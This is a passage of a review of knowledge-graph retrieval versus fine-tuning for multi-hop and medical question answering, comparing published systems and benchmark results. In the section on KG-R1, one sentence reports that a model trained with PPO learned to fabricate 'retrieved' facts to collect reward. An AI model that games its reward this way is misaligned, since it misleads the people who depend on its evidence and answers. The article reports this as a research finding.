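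For summaries, the result depends on how they are evaluated. Microsoft's researchers had a language model compare summaries and found that global search beat text retrieval. When Han and colleagues repeated this kind of test, swapping the order of the two summaries sometimes reversed the model's preference. The model still consistently preferred global search for diversity and text retrieval for covering what the question asked. Global search generally did worse than text retrieval when their outputs were compared with summaries written by people. However, the human-written summaries mostly concern particular characters or events rather than the broad themes that global search is designed for.

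### Too little and too much

A retrieval method can find more of the needed evidence and still lead to worse answers. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on complex questions about novels, the original HippoRAG found 87.9% of the needed evidence, compared with 64.5% for text retrieval, but its answers were less accurate (38.5% against 42.9%). The material it retrieved was much less relevant to the question on average, so the model probably had trouble picking out the useful parts. HippoRAG 2 found less of the evidence (69.8%) but retrieved more relevant material, and answer accuracy rose to 53.4%.

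*Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) reports an extreme case in which following links through a graph added at least one unhelpful passage for 170 of 200 questions and, for only 6, recovered a passage that text search had missed. The answers still improved slightly, but the answering model was very small, so results might differ with a current one.

Wrong facts hurt answers more than irrelevant ones. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested six models with correct or incorrect graph facts in the prompt. Under strict instructions, scores averaged 0.579 with correct facts and 0.005 with wrong ones. Correct facts raised scores by 0.809 on one-hop questions but by only 0.147 on four-hop questions, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

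When the prompt contained only the facts for the current hop, the score was 0.057 lower than when it contained all the facts together. Changing the order of the triples made almost no difference.

Graph searches can also start at the wrong node. In a medical note, "MI" might mean myocardial infarction or mitral insufficiency, a leaking heart valve. If the program chooses the wrong one, every triple it collects may be true but irrelevant to the patient. *BYOKG-RAG* (Mavromatis, Adeshina and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a weakness of letting a language model walk through a graph.

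Polonuer, Vittor and colleagues try to make the starting point less important in *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration* (2026). Their model can search all node descriptions by keyword or look at one node's neighbours, and it can switch between the two at any time, so if the first node doesn't lead to the answer, it can search for another. Across three graphs covering shopping, academic papers and medicine, its top result was right 59.1% of the time without any training.

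Prompt length varies widely between systems. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on novels, prompts averaged 879 tokens with text retrieval, 1,008 with HippoRAG 2, and 38,707 with Microsoft's local search. For Microsoft's global search, the paper reports up to 40,000 tokens in one place and an average of 331,375 in another.

Building a graph also takes a lot of compute. For LongBench-v2, a test on long documents, Han and colleagues' language models processed about 187 million tokens to build the HippoRAG 2 graph, search it and answer the questions. Text retrieval needed about 0.6 million. Both methods also needed a similar amount of embedding work, which takes little compute. HippoRAG 2 scored higher than text retrieval on questions about several documents, 40.3% against 35.1%, but lower on questions about a single document. The percentages would match 31 and 27 correct answers out of 77, so the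 difference may be only four questions.

Search times are less predictable. On MultiHop-RAG, collecting triples took eight times as long as text retrieval, mainly because a language model helped expand the search. Microsoft's GraphRAG was slightly faster than text retrieval once its summaries existed.

### Longer prompts and repeated searches

With a model that accepts around a million tokens, a system can skip retrieval for small collections. The 44,561 triples in the Princeton group's UMLS-based graph would take roughly 670,000 tokens at 15 tokens each, so the graph could fit in one prompt. PrimeKG would need about 60 million tokens. Even when a graph fits, the model might use the facts poorly, and it would have to process the whole graph for each question unless the system stored the processed graph for reuse.

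Repeated search has probably made a bigger difference. A capable model can read the first results, identify what is missing and search again, which gives text retrieval some of the chaining that a graph provides. Kim and colleagues' system first tries to answer the whole question from retrieved passages. If it can't, it splits the question in two, answers the first part and uses that answer to search for the second. Always splitting the question lowered the share of exactly right answers by 3.4 points compared with splitting only when necessary.

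On MuSiQue's full collection of 139,416 passages, Kim and colleagues' text-only system scored 11.6 points higher in exact-match accuracy than PropRAG, a graph-based system. Tests of graph systems usually use much smaller pools, such as 11,656 passages for MuSiQue and 9,811 for HotpotQA, whose full collection has 5.2 million. On the small pools, the text-only system led PropRAG by an average of 5.6 points. Kim and colleagues were testing their own method, but their results show that multi-hop questions don't necessarily require a graph.

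Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, let the same model search repeatedly through either plain text or one of five graph-based systems, with equal retrieval budgets. Repeated search greatly improved text retrieval and narrowed its gap with graph retrieval, especially when the model had learned to search through reinforcement learning. The graph-based systems still did better on complex multi-hop questions, and their searches behaved more consistently.

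Most of these tests used models that are now weak, and it isn't obvious that better ones need graphs less. In Sun and colleagues' tests on CWQ, graph search added 23.5 points for GPT-4 but only 18.5 for the weaker Llama 2. The choice may depend on how many questions people will ask. A graph requires most of its computation before the first question, while repeated search requires more for every question. If repeated search used an extra 10,000 tokens per question, the 184.5 million tokens needed to build the LongBench-v2 graph would be recovered only after about 18,000 questions.

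## Training a model to search or obey the graph

Models trained by the Princeton method answer without the graph, while Think-on-Graph uses a model to search the graph without further training. Several systems combine training with search. They use paths as training examples or rewards, mainly to teach the model where to look in the graph, which it still consults for every question.

### Planning a route before looking anything up

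Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, started this line of work. Their model first writes a plan, a sequence of relations with no entities in it. One of their questions asks what type of government the country with the Northern District has:

1. The model writes a plan with two relations, "first-level division of" and "form of government".
2. A program starts at Northern District and follows those relations through Freebase, reaching Israel and then "parliamentary system".
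3. The model reads the question and the retrieved path, then writes the answer with an explanation.

Relations change less often than the facts they connect. If Israel changed its system of government and Freebase recorded the change, the same plan would return the new answer.

To write usable plans, the model has to learn which relations the graph contains. Training maximises

$$\log P_\theta(a\mid q,\mathcal{Z}^*_K,\mathcal{G})+\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}^*|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{Z}^*}\log P_\theta(z\mid q)$$

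where $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $\mathcal{G}$ the graph. $\mathcal{Z}^*$ is the set of plans that follow the shortest paths from the question's entities to the answer, and $\mathcal{Z}^*_K$ is a sample of $K$ of them. The first term trains the model to answer from retrieved paths, and the second trains the same model to write the plans.

The objective comes from a lower bound on the probability of the right answer:

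$$\log P(a\mid q,\mathcal{G})\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\log P_\theta(a\mid q,z,\mathcal{G})\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(z)\,\|\,P_\theta(z\mid q)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the distribution of good plans, which nobody knows. Luo and colleagues assume that all the shortest paths are equally good, so if there are two, training pushes the model towards giving each a probability of one half. This is risky because the correct path may not be the shortest. For the question about the newspaper *Khorshid*, the shortcut through the newspaper's own language takes one hop and the correct path takes two, so keeping only the shortest paths would discard the correct one.

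They trained Llama 2 7B on questions from WebQSP and CWQ and had it write three plans per question. Its top answer was right for 85.7% of WebQSP questions and 62.6% of CWQ questions, compared with 82.1% and 55.7% for the best earlier systems in their comparison. They also removed or replaced parts of the method and measured F1:

| Version | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.8 | 56.2 |
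| No plan and no retrieved paths | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Randomly chosen paths | 35.2 | 37.6 |
| All retrieved answers, without the final reasoning | 49.6 | 22.3 |
| Most common retrieved answers | 48.0 | 26.5 |

The final reasoning step matters because even a good plan can retrieve wrong answers along with right ones. When the question asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series, the plan returns both Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium, because Freebase lists both as stadiums of the St. Louis Cardinals. The model correctly chooses Busch Stadium, although neither path gives a reason to prefer it. It presumably learned in its original training that the Cardinals use Roger Dean Stadium for spring training.

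The plans also help models that were not involved in the training. When ChatGPT was given the paths retrieved using the plans, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 81.5% on WebQSP and from 39.9% to 52.7% on CWQ.

### Blocking steps that are not in the graph

The model in *Reasoning on Graphs* can still write a plan that the graph doesn't support, or misstate a path it has read. In a follow-up, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, make it impossible for the model to write a path that isn't in the graph:

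1. A program collects every path of up to two hops from the question's entities and converts each one to a string of tokens.
2. It stores the strings in a prefix tree, where strings that begin the same way share a branch until they differ.
3. While the model writes a path, the program sets the probability of every token that would leave the tree to zero.
4. When the path is complete, the program lifts the block and the model writes a candidate answer.

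The probability of a path $w$ becomes

$$\prod_i P_\phi(w_i\mid q,w_{<i})\;C(w_i\mid w_{<i})$$

where $C$ is 1 if the tokens so far, including $w_i$, begin a stored path, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model has written "diabetes → predisposes to →" and the tree continues only with kidney disease or eye disease. The model might prefer "heart" with a probability of 0.6, but the program rules it out, leaving "kidney" and "eye".

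The model writes ten paths in parallel, each with a candidate answer. A general model such as ChatGPT then reads all ten and writes the final answer.

This guarantees that every step on a path exists in the graph. It doesn't constrain the candidate answers or the final answer, and a real path may not answer the question. In one example, the question is who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, and the path goes from Ferguson to his son Thomas to Thomas's mother, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. She is Ferguson's wife, but the path shows only that they have a child together. For someone else, the same relations could lead to a former partner.

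Choosing a relevant path takes training. With the block in place but no fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B wrote paths from which ChatGPT found a right answer for only 28.3% of WebQSP questions. ChatGPT alone found one for 59.3%, so the real but irrelevant paths probably misled it. After Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on shortest paths, ChatGPT found a right answer from its paths for 92.7% of questions. With paths from a fine-tuned model of only half a billion parameters, the figure was still 87.5%.

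On CWQ, the full system found a right answer for up to 75.8% of questions. Removing the block hardly changed that rate, but only 48.1% of the right answers then came with a path that exists in the graph. With the block, all right answers did, as the design ensures. For complex questions, then, the block mainly makes the explanation checkable. On WebQSP, removing the block lowered both measures. In one example, the unconstrained model wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered that he is from Mobile, Alabama.

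Because the program builds a new tree for each question, it can switch to another graph without retraining. Luo and colleagues gave their Freebase-trained model the QA-GNN medical graph, which was used in the first Princeton experiments. On MedQA, accuracy rose from 64% to 66% with ChatGPT writing the answers and from 75% to 79% with GPT-4o-mini. With another graph, ChatGPT gained six points on a test of everyday knowledge. Luo and colleagues suggest that medical graphs are harder because following them takes specialist knowledge.

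### Learning to query a graph over several turns

A model can also learn to search by trial and error. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes KG-R1, a system from MIT, the University of Virginia and IBM, in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model sends queries to a graph server. The server accepts four kinds of query: list the relations that leave an entity, list those that arrive at it, follow a relation forwards, or follow it backwards. The model has up to five turns. To find the capital of the state whose largest city is Chicago, it could use all five to list Chicago's relations, follow one to Illinois, list Illinois's relations, follow one to Springfield, and answer.

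The team trained it with a form of GRPO, using 16 attempts per question. The score for turn $t$ is

$$G_t=r_t+\lambda R$$

The turn reward $r_t$ gives 0.5 for a properly formatted response, 0.5 for a valid query that returns something and, on the last turn, 0.5 for a properly formatted answer. $R$, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, applies to the whole attempt. It gives up to 1 for the answer and another 1 if a correct answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved facts.

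KG-R1's training compares each turn's score with the average over all turns in all 16 attempts, so it can encourage one query and discourage another in the same attempt. The Princeton path reward can't do this because it gives one score to the whole response. However, KG-R1's turn reward checks only whether a query works, not whether it leads towards the answer.

Learning to write working queries was still worth a lot. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

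| Version | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.8 | 65.3 |
| No turn rewards | 69.3 | 52.0 |
| No reward for retrieving the answer | 78.7 | 62.6 |
| No separate credit for each turn | 79.4 | 64.1 |
| PPO instead of GRPO | 59.6 | 35.7 |

With PPO, the model learned to cheat by making up "retrieved" facts in the expected format to collect the reward.

KG-R1 roughly matched ReKnoS, an untrained search system that scored 84.7% and 65.6% with a Qwen model almost 80 times as large. KG-R1 generated about half as many tokens per WebQSP question (309 compared with 592), but it processed more input, so its total was higher (3,237 compared with 2,796).

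Some of the model's correct answers didn't come from the graph. On CWQ, a correct answer appeared among the retrieved facts for only 52.1% of questions, yet the model answered 65.3% correctly. For at least 13% of questions, it must have relied on its own memory or guessed.

The tests also made searching easier than it would be in practice. For each question, the server held only a small piece of Freebase, which the team had cut out around the question's entities and the correct answers. The team could not have prepared these pieces without already knowing the answers.

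The team tested whether the skill transfers by training KG-R1 on WebQSP and then changing the graph behind the server without further training. The other systems in the table are untrained searches that use Qwen3-235B. Plan-on-Graph resembles Think-on-Graph but can go back and correct a wrong turn. The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered correctly.

| Test | Graph | Questions | KG-R1, 3B | Plan-on-Graph, 235B | Think-on-Graph, 235B |
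|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Freebase | 1,000 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 41.3 |
| GrailQA | Freebase | 1,000 | 68.6 | 77.9 | 53.2 |
| T-REx | Wikidata | 5,000 | 83.4 | 78.8 | 77.0 |
| QALD-10 | Wikidata | 333 | 42.0 | 52.6 | 57.8 |

KG-R1 has the highest score over all the questions combined, with 77.5%, ahead of Plan-on-Graph with 76.0%. But 68% of the questions come from T-REx, and most of those ask for a single fact, such as Albert Einstein's occupation. If the four tests count equally, Plan-on-Graph leads by 69.3% to 65.8%. KG-R1 had trained on Freebase questions, so only the two Wikidata tests involve a new graph. It did best on one and worst on the other, whose questions people wrote by hand. A 3B model that can use an unfamiliar graph this well is impressive, but the skill seems to transfer better to simple lookups than to harder questions.

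### Rewarding whole triples

In KG-R1, the reward doesn't depend on which path the model takes. *Explore-on-Graph* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for following a reference path. Its model gets a piece of the graph in its prompt and searches that text as it reasons, instead of sending queries.

They first fine-tuned the model on traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had received the same kind of prompt. They then used GRPO with the F1 score of the answer as the reward. In a second round of GRPO, the reward became

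$$R=F_1+\alpha\,\frac{m}{|T|}$$

where $|T|$ is the number of triples on the reference path and $m$ is the number that the trace mentions in full. A triple counts only if its head, relation and tail all appear. A trace that names diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia but none of the relations would earn nothing for the path, although it would get full marks from Kansal and Jha's word count. The program still doesn't check that the three parts appear together, or that the trace presents the triple as true.

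Most question sets don't come with reference paths. For those, a program finds the paths between the question and the answer, and a language model rejects any that don't fit the question. This should remove many of the accidental paths that *Reasoning on Graphs* would learn from.

Yan and colleagues want the model to explore unusual routes. For a question about Google employees who live in London, the obvious path goes straight from Google to its employees, but someone at YouTube, which Google owns, is also a valid answer. The share of reference triples the model found on CWQ rose from 61.5% after fine-tuning to 68.9% with the answer reward, and to 72.3% with both the answer reward and the path reward. The last rise is weak evidence that rewarding a reference path doesn't discourage exploration, because the path reward directly rewards the model for mentioning those triples.

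The effect on answers is better evidence:

| | WebQSP F1 | CWQ F1 | Tokens per WebQSP response | Tokens per CWQ response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 77.3 | 70.8 | 926 | 2,067 |
| Answer and path reward | 81.3 | 73.9 | 851 | 1,528 |

The path reward improved the answers and shortened the responses, so the model wasn't just listing more terms to raise its score. The gains are a little larger than the 2.66 points in Kansal and Jha's comparison, and they appear on two tests. However, the path reward came in a separate round of training, and if the answer-only model skipped that round, it also had less training.

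In another variant of the same experiment, Yan and colleagues used the hit rate instead of F1 as the answer reward, and the hit rate fell from 92.8% to 65.5% on WebQSP. This drop is harder to explain, because training usually improves the score it rewards. Something else may have gone wrong in that run.

The best version, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had a hit rate of 86.6% on CWQ. GPT-5, now well out of date, scored 74.1% with the same prompts but had no training on CWQ questions. Yan and colleagues also split CWQ questions by number of hops. Explore-on-Graph scored 83.5% on one-hop questions and 76.8% on those with four or more, while Graph-constrained Reasoning fell from 79.0% to 47.7%. The latter uses a tree of two-hop paths, which probably explains much of that fall.

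Explore-on-Graph depends on fine-tuning as well as rewards. Without the initial traces, F1 was 65.8 on WebQSP and 63.1 on CWQ.

### Recorded searches and better tools

Few datasets show a model how to search a large graph. *Wikidata Search Traces* (Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues, October 2026) released 10,235 recorded searches of a fixed copy of Wikidata from February. The copy has about 48 million entities and 262 million facts.

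The program creates the harder questions by starting with the answer and gradually hiding the clues. One question is which race took place at the Circuit de Monaco as part of the 1986 Formula One World Championship. The program can replace the circuit's name with two conditions, that it is a street circuit and that its sport is motor racing. The solver then has to identify the circuit.

For a seed answer $s$ and a proposed set of conditions $B$, the program requires

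$$T_B=\{s\}\quad\text{and}\quad |T_{B\setminus\{c\}}|\ge 2\ \text{ for each } c\in B$$

where $T_B$ is the set of entities that fit the whole question, and $T_{B\setminus\{c\}}$ is the set that fits when condition $c$ is missing. The question must have exactly one answer, and dropping any new condition must let in another. The Princeton pipeline has no such test, which may be why a model can answer some of its five-hop questions from a single fact. The check has a gap, because conditions added later can make an earlier one unnecessary.

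Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted the questions, and Chenene and colleagues kept the 10,235 searches that ended in the right answer. Only 672 of these involve several hops. The rest look up one fact about a named entity, and half of those took a single turn. Gemini also had hints about the route, which the published prompts leave out. A model trained on these searches would therefore encounter fewer dead ends in training than in real use. Even with the hints, Gemini failed on 552 of the 1,224 multi-hop questions it tried.

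Nobody has yet reported training a model on the traces, though Chenene and colleagues plan to fine-tune one with about 12 billion parameters. Their published gains come from the harness, the software that connects a model to the graph. In an ordinary setup, the model calls one of 13 graph functions and the result goes into its prompt. With the harness, the model writes Python code that can make thousands of calls, store the results in variables and print only what the model needs. The code can also call a language model to interpret selected results.

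| Model and setup | Single-entity questions, of 50 | Multi-hop questions, of 50 | Total | Graph calls per multi-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna, direct calls | 40 | 9 | 49 | 13 |
| gpt-6-luna, harness | 42 | 19 | 61 | 15,575 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct calls | 40 | 20 | 60 | 45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, harness | 46 | 28 | 74 | 620 |

Each model had the same weights and graph functions in both setups. On multi-hop questions, gpt-6-luna reached the entity it was looking for in 35 runs with the harness and 17 without it, and Qwen in 39 and 27. Once a model had reached the entity, it answered correctly about as often in either setup, so the harness helped with searching rather than with interpreting what the search found.

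It is less clear which feature helped. Chenene and colleagues credit keeping results out of the prompt, and gpt-6-luna did make about 1,200 times as many graph calls while using only 15% more tokens. But they didn't limit both setups to the same number of calls, so much of the gain may come from searching more. Eight of Qwen's direct-call runs on multi-hop questions also ended with an empty reply, which matches its entire gain on those questions, so a technical fault could account for part of it. With only 100 questions, each model's total gain is also close to the margin of error, although the improvement in both models is some evidence that the gain is real.

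### Generating questions to train the search

Most of these methods need questions with known answers, which an organisation that has just built a graph from its own documents won't have. Lagnese and Gaur (2026), in *SelfGraphRAG*, generate them from the graph. A language model writes one kind of question from two-hop paths and another from three links that point to the same entity. They use the questions to train a retriever, a neural network that selects the part of the graph relevant to a question. Llama 2 7B writes the answers, and its weights stay fixed. Training looks for

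$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\Big[\ell\big(\mathrm{LM}(q,f_\theta(q,\mathcal{G})),\,a\big)\Big]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the retriever and $\ell$ measures how improbable the language model finds the right answer, given the retrieved facts. No one has to mark which facts are relevant, because the retriever learns from whether its choices help.

On MultiHop-RAG, SelfGraphRAG scored an F1 of 24.6, compared with 2.6 for text retrieval and 1.0 for LightRAG, which finds graph facts by comparing embeddings. These baselines are suspiciously weak. Text retrieval was 1.0% accurate in the SelfGraphRAG evaluation, but 67.0% accurate in Han and colleagues' tests on the same question set with a newer Llama model.

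The scoring may explain much of the difference. F1 combines recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response, with precision, the share of the response's words that belong to the reference answer. Text retrieval had a recall of 26.7%, not far below SelfGraphRAG's 31.5%, but its precision was 1.9%, compared with SelfGraphRAG's 23.7%. A system that gives the right name in a long paragraph would also have much lower precision than recall. Lagnese and Gaur blame irrelevant retrieved facts for LightRAG's low precision, but the measure counts words in the response, not in the retrieved material.

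The gains on the other tests are smaller. On MoreHopQA, SelfGraphRAG had an F1 of 12.6, compared with 9.2 for the best baseline. On PubMedQA, it answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 51.6% for text retrieval. But "yes" is the correct answer to 276 of the 500 questions, so always answering "yes" would also score 55.2%.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Omne-R1*, apply the same idea to a model that searches the graph itself. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wrote 73,627 questions from 20 automatically built graphs, about 52,000 of them with three or more hops. The searching model first trains by reinforcement learning with the reward

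$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times(0.1+0.9\,R_{\text{result}})$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and $R_{\text{result}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. A well-formatted wrong answer therefore earns 0.1, and a right answer earns nothing if the format is completely wrong. The model then goes through fine-tuning, partly on searches it produced itself, and a second round of reinforcement learning.

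A program checks that every path is connected, and DeepSeek-R1 reviews the questions, but errors in the graph can pass both checks. One published path starts at Madame de Merret, a character in a story by Balzac, and passes through her house, the town and a lawyer before ending at the Comtesse de Merret. The question is who inherited the house, and the expected answer is the countess. Madame de Merret and the countess are the same woman in the story, but the graph has two nodes for her, so the model would learn that she inherited her own house.

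## Trained-in facts and retrieved facts compared

Two studies, one by Dedhia and colleagues and one by Kansal and Jha, showed that a model answers questions from a medical graph better after training on that graph. They mainly compared their trained models with models that had no access to the graph, such as the original QwQ, o3 and GPT-5.2. These comparisons don't show whether a hospital that already has a good graph would do better to train a model on it or let a model search it.

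### The case for each

The argument for training is mostly about skill. Dedhia and colleagues compare a model to a student who becomes an expert by working through a textbook from the basics, not by reading encyclopaedia entries. They criticise systems that depend on "static external retrievers" and expect small specialist models to use less energy than large general ones. Their best evidence is that the original QwQ often stated the facts on a path and still chose the wrong answer. Retrieval wouldn't fix these errors, because the model already had the facts.

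For clinics that run a small model on their own computers, Buskila (2026) concludes in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* that choosing a model already trained on medicine is a more reliable improvement than building a search system.

*Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (Klila, Bannour Souihi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual case for retrieval: people can inspect the retrieved path, the program can follow links over several hops, and changes to the graph take effect without retraining. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that retrieval consistently outperformed fine-tuning in earlier evaluations, both on facts the models had already learned and on new ones.

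In *Knowledge Graphs*, Kellogg (2026) reluctantly comes to favor graphs. They are hard to build and leave out whatever their designers thought unimportant, but ordinary code can search them completely with little compute. For a patient who takes ten drugs, for example, a program can check all 45 pairs for interactions, while a language model working from memory may skip some.

### Tests with the same facts or the same model

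Klila and colleagues come closest to testing both methods on one graph. They built a graph of 3.4 million concepts from the 2024 UMLS and turned it into about 100 million words of text. They then trained two older models further on that text: BERT, which fills in missing words, and BioBERT, a version already trained on biomedical papers. They instead had Llama 3 8B search the graph for each question. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

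| Model and method | PubMedQA before | PubMedQA after | BioASQ before | BioASQ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the graph | 50.7 | 53.0 | 66.6 | 71.6 |
| BioBERT, trained on the graph | 52.8 | 54.2 | 79.7 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, searching the graph | 51.2 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

Klila and colleagues say that using one source isolates the effect of how a model gets its facts. But the models differ too, and Llama is many times larger than BERT. The training text consisted of separate facts and definitions, with no reasoning along paths. BioASQ has only 140 test questions, so Llama's gain there is seven questions. On PubMedQA, every score in the table is below the 55.2% that a program would get by always answering "yes".

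Buskila's experiment is better controlled, although it uses text instead of a graph. It compares Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with MedGemma 4B, which Google trained further on medical material. Buskila tested both on the 1,273 MedQA questions, with and without passages retrieved from a collection of exam explanations. Gemma scored 46.4% alone and 47.3% with retrieval. MedGemma scored 53.3% alone and 51.4% with retrieval.

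The medical training therefore added 6.8 points, while retrieval had no statistically significant effect on either model. Retrieval still changed many answers. It corrected 156 of Gemma's and made 145 correct ones wrong, and for MedGemma the counts were 124 and 148. A search that returned better passages, or a larger model that could tell good passages from bad ones, might have done much better. Training and retrieval also drew on different material, so the result favours one particular trained model over one particular search.

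Retrieval looks much stronger when the facts are new. For *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 10,000 four-option questions about events of 2024 and tested three models whose original training ended before those events. They compared retrieval with two kinds of fine-tuning, one on the Wikipedia articles and one on questions about them. Accuracy is again in per cent.

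| Model | No help | Trained on articles | Retrieval | Trained on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Training on articles barely helped, while training on questions beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points. However, the training and test questions came from the same short passages. For each passage, DeepSeek-R1 wrote two training questions and GPT-4 wrote two test questions. The trained models also had a special output layer for choosing among the options, while the retrieval models had only three worked examples in the prompt.

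Practice with exam-style questions probably explains much of that lead. Yang and colleagues ran the same comparison on QASC, a set of school science questions with eight answer options each. Training on questions raised accuracy from 34–46% to 78–87%, although most of the science was presumably already in the models' earlier training data.

Path training may have a similar effect. Kansal and Jha checked how much each ICD-Bench question overlapped with the training paths. Their model answered 82.0% of questions correctly when no triple on the test path had appeared in training, and 78.4% when three consecutive triples had. Only about 1% of the test questions had that much overlap, but they saw no clear trend at other levels. They take this as evidence that the model learned to combine facts instead of memorising paths. It also suggests that storing the graph's facts accounts for less of the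 improvement than one might expect, either because Qwen3 already knew them or because it mainly learned how to handle this kind of question.

### The missing experiment

A direct comparison needs one base model, one graph and one set of questions, with four arms:

| Arm | Weights | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Path-trained alone | trained on the graph | question |
| Retrieval | original | question and search results |
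| Correct path supplied | original | question and the path behind it |
| Path-trained with retrieval | trained on the graph | question and search results |

The original model without help would be the baseline. ICD-Bench would suit this comparison well because each question has a recorded path and the graph is small enough to search easily. The researchers already have the trained models, so they would only need to build a search and run the new prompts.

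If the original model did much better when given the correct path than when given search results, the search would be the weak point. If it still did badly with the correct path, it would have trouble using facts, and path training would help in a way that better search could not. Comparing the trained model with and without retrieval would show whether it still lacks facts after training.

The supplied path usually ends at the answer, so it nearly gives the answer away. Researchers could hide the path among other true triples about the same patient and the wrong options. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* suggests that these extra triples do little harm. When a set of 50 triples always included the needed ones, replacing all the others with triples from an unrelated question changed the average score by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

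The same work also shows how easily differences between prompts can distort this kind of experiment. An early version told models with graph facts to use only those facts, but let models without them answer freely. The graph then seemed to lower scores by 0.082 on three-hop questions and 0.338 on four-hop questions. The apparent harm disappeared when both conditions used the same instruction. The instruction alone had cut the score of models without graph facts from 0.299 to 0.035.

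All the arms should therefore let the model use its own knowledge. When the six models in that study could do so, they scored 0.627 with the correct facts and 0.299 without any, although the prompt for the second condition was worded differently. The difference is the best available estimate of how much supplying the right facts helps, but it comes from general questions about Wikidata, and none of the models had trained on paths.

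One more control would separate knowledge of the facts from practice with the type of question. The researchers could train a model on questions from half of the graph and test it on questions from the other half. If it did nearly as well as a model trained on the whole graph, much of the path-trained arm's score would come from familiarity with how the questions are written. The researchers should then give the retrieval arm the same practice before comparing the two.

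### One changed drug interaction

In 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that omeprazole, a common treatment for stomach acid, makes the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel less effective. Suppose a hospital had built both kinds of system on a 2008 knowledge graph.

In the retrieval system, an editor adds the triple (omeprazole, weakens, clopidogrel) and a program updates the search index. The system can then retrieve the triple when a question names both drugs. It may miss the triple when a question mentions a patient's "heartburn tablets", unless it works out which drug the patient takes. If the system also stores summaries that a language model wrote from the graph, someone has to regenerate the ones that mention either drug.

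The trained system takes more work:

1. The pipeline writes new questions and traces for the triple and for paths that include it.
2. Engineers remove old training examples that conflict with it. Searching the paths won't find them all, because Gemini added many claims to the traces from its own knowledge. A trace about ulcers might recommend omeprazole to someone on clopidogrel even though neither drug is on the path.
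3. They fine-tune again. They can start from the original weights, which took about 160 GPU-hours for one QwQ-Med model, or give the existing model a short extra round.
4. They test the new fact and check that the model hasn't lost others.

Fine-tuning seems to add facts fairly well if the training includes questions about them. Fonseka and Jha's models answered 96–98% of their check questions correctly after one round of one-hop training, though Qwen3 probably knew many of those facts already. Training on text alone is much less effective. Yang and colleagues' models gained only 4 to 7 points from the articles about 2024, even after 20 passes through them.

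The extra round of training can also damage other knowledge. In a small pilot in *CRMA* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model answered 86% of test questions about dogs correctly after training on them as a subject. Further fine-tuning lowered this to 78% when the new material was unrelated and 74% when it was related, so keeping an update close to the original subject didn't protect the old facts. BioBERT's 4-point fall on BioASQ after training on the UMLS may be another example, although 4 points is only about six questions.

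Replacing something a model has already learned is probably harder than adding something new, and none of these experiments tests replacement. Before 2009, doctors often gave omeprazole to patients on clopidogrel to protect the stomach, and a model may have learned that advice from thousands of pages. After an update, it might correctly describe the interaction when asked about the two drugs together, but still suggest omeprazole when asked how to prevent a stomach bleed in a patient on clopidogrel. A fair test would include both questions. Retrieval can also fail on the second question if the search covers clopidogrel and stomach bleeding but not omeprazole.

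### Private data and deletion

Companies mostly use retrieval when a model has to answer questions about documents its developer didn't train it on, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). One reason is that a retrieval system can check who is asking before it searches, so a nurse on one ward sees only that ward's records. A trained model has no comparable barrier between its facts, so anyone who can question it may be able to extract anything it learned.

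Retrieval also exposes patient data if an outside company runs the model, because the hospital sends the company the retrieved facts with every question. A trained model on the hospital's own computers avoids this during use. But making the training data with the Princeton method would expose the same information once, since Gemini has to read the paths to write the questions and traces.

Deleting a record is simpler with retrieval. An administrator removes it from the graph, the search index and any stored copies or logs. With a trained model, the only sure method is to return to weights from before it saw the record and retrain without it. Returning is easy for QwQ-Med, because removing its LoRA matrices would restore the original QwQ, but this would also remove everything else the model had learned from the graph. A hospital could limit the loss by training separate matrices for each department,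 though a question that spans two departments might then need both sets.

Training on private material can still be a worthwhile alternative to retrieval. *CRMA* also reports a pilot on people's personal notes, comparing a fine-tuned model of 1.1 billion parameters with a retrieval system that used the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one of the collections, the small model won all ten comparisons that required inference from the notes. Retrieval won some of the other comparisons, and ten questions are too few to settle much.

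### When training pays for itself

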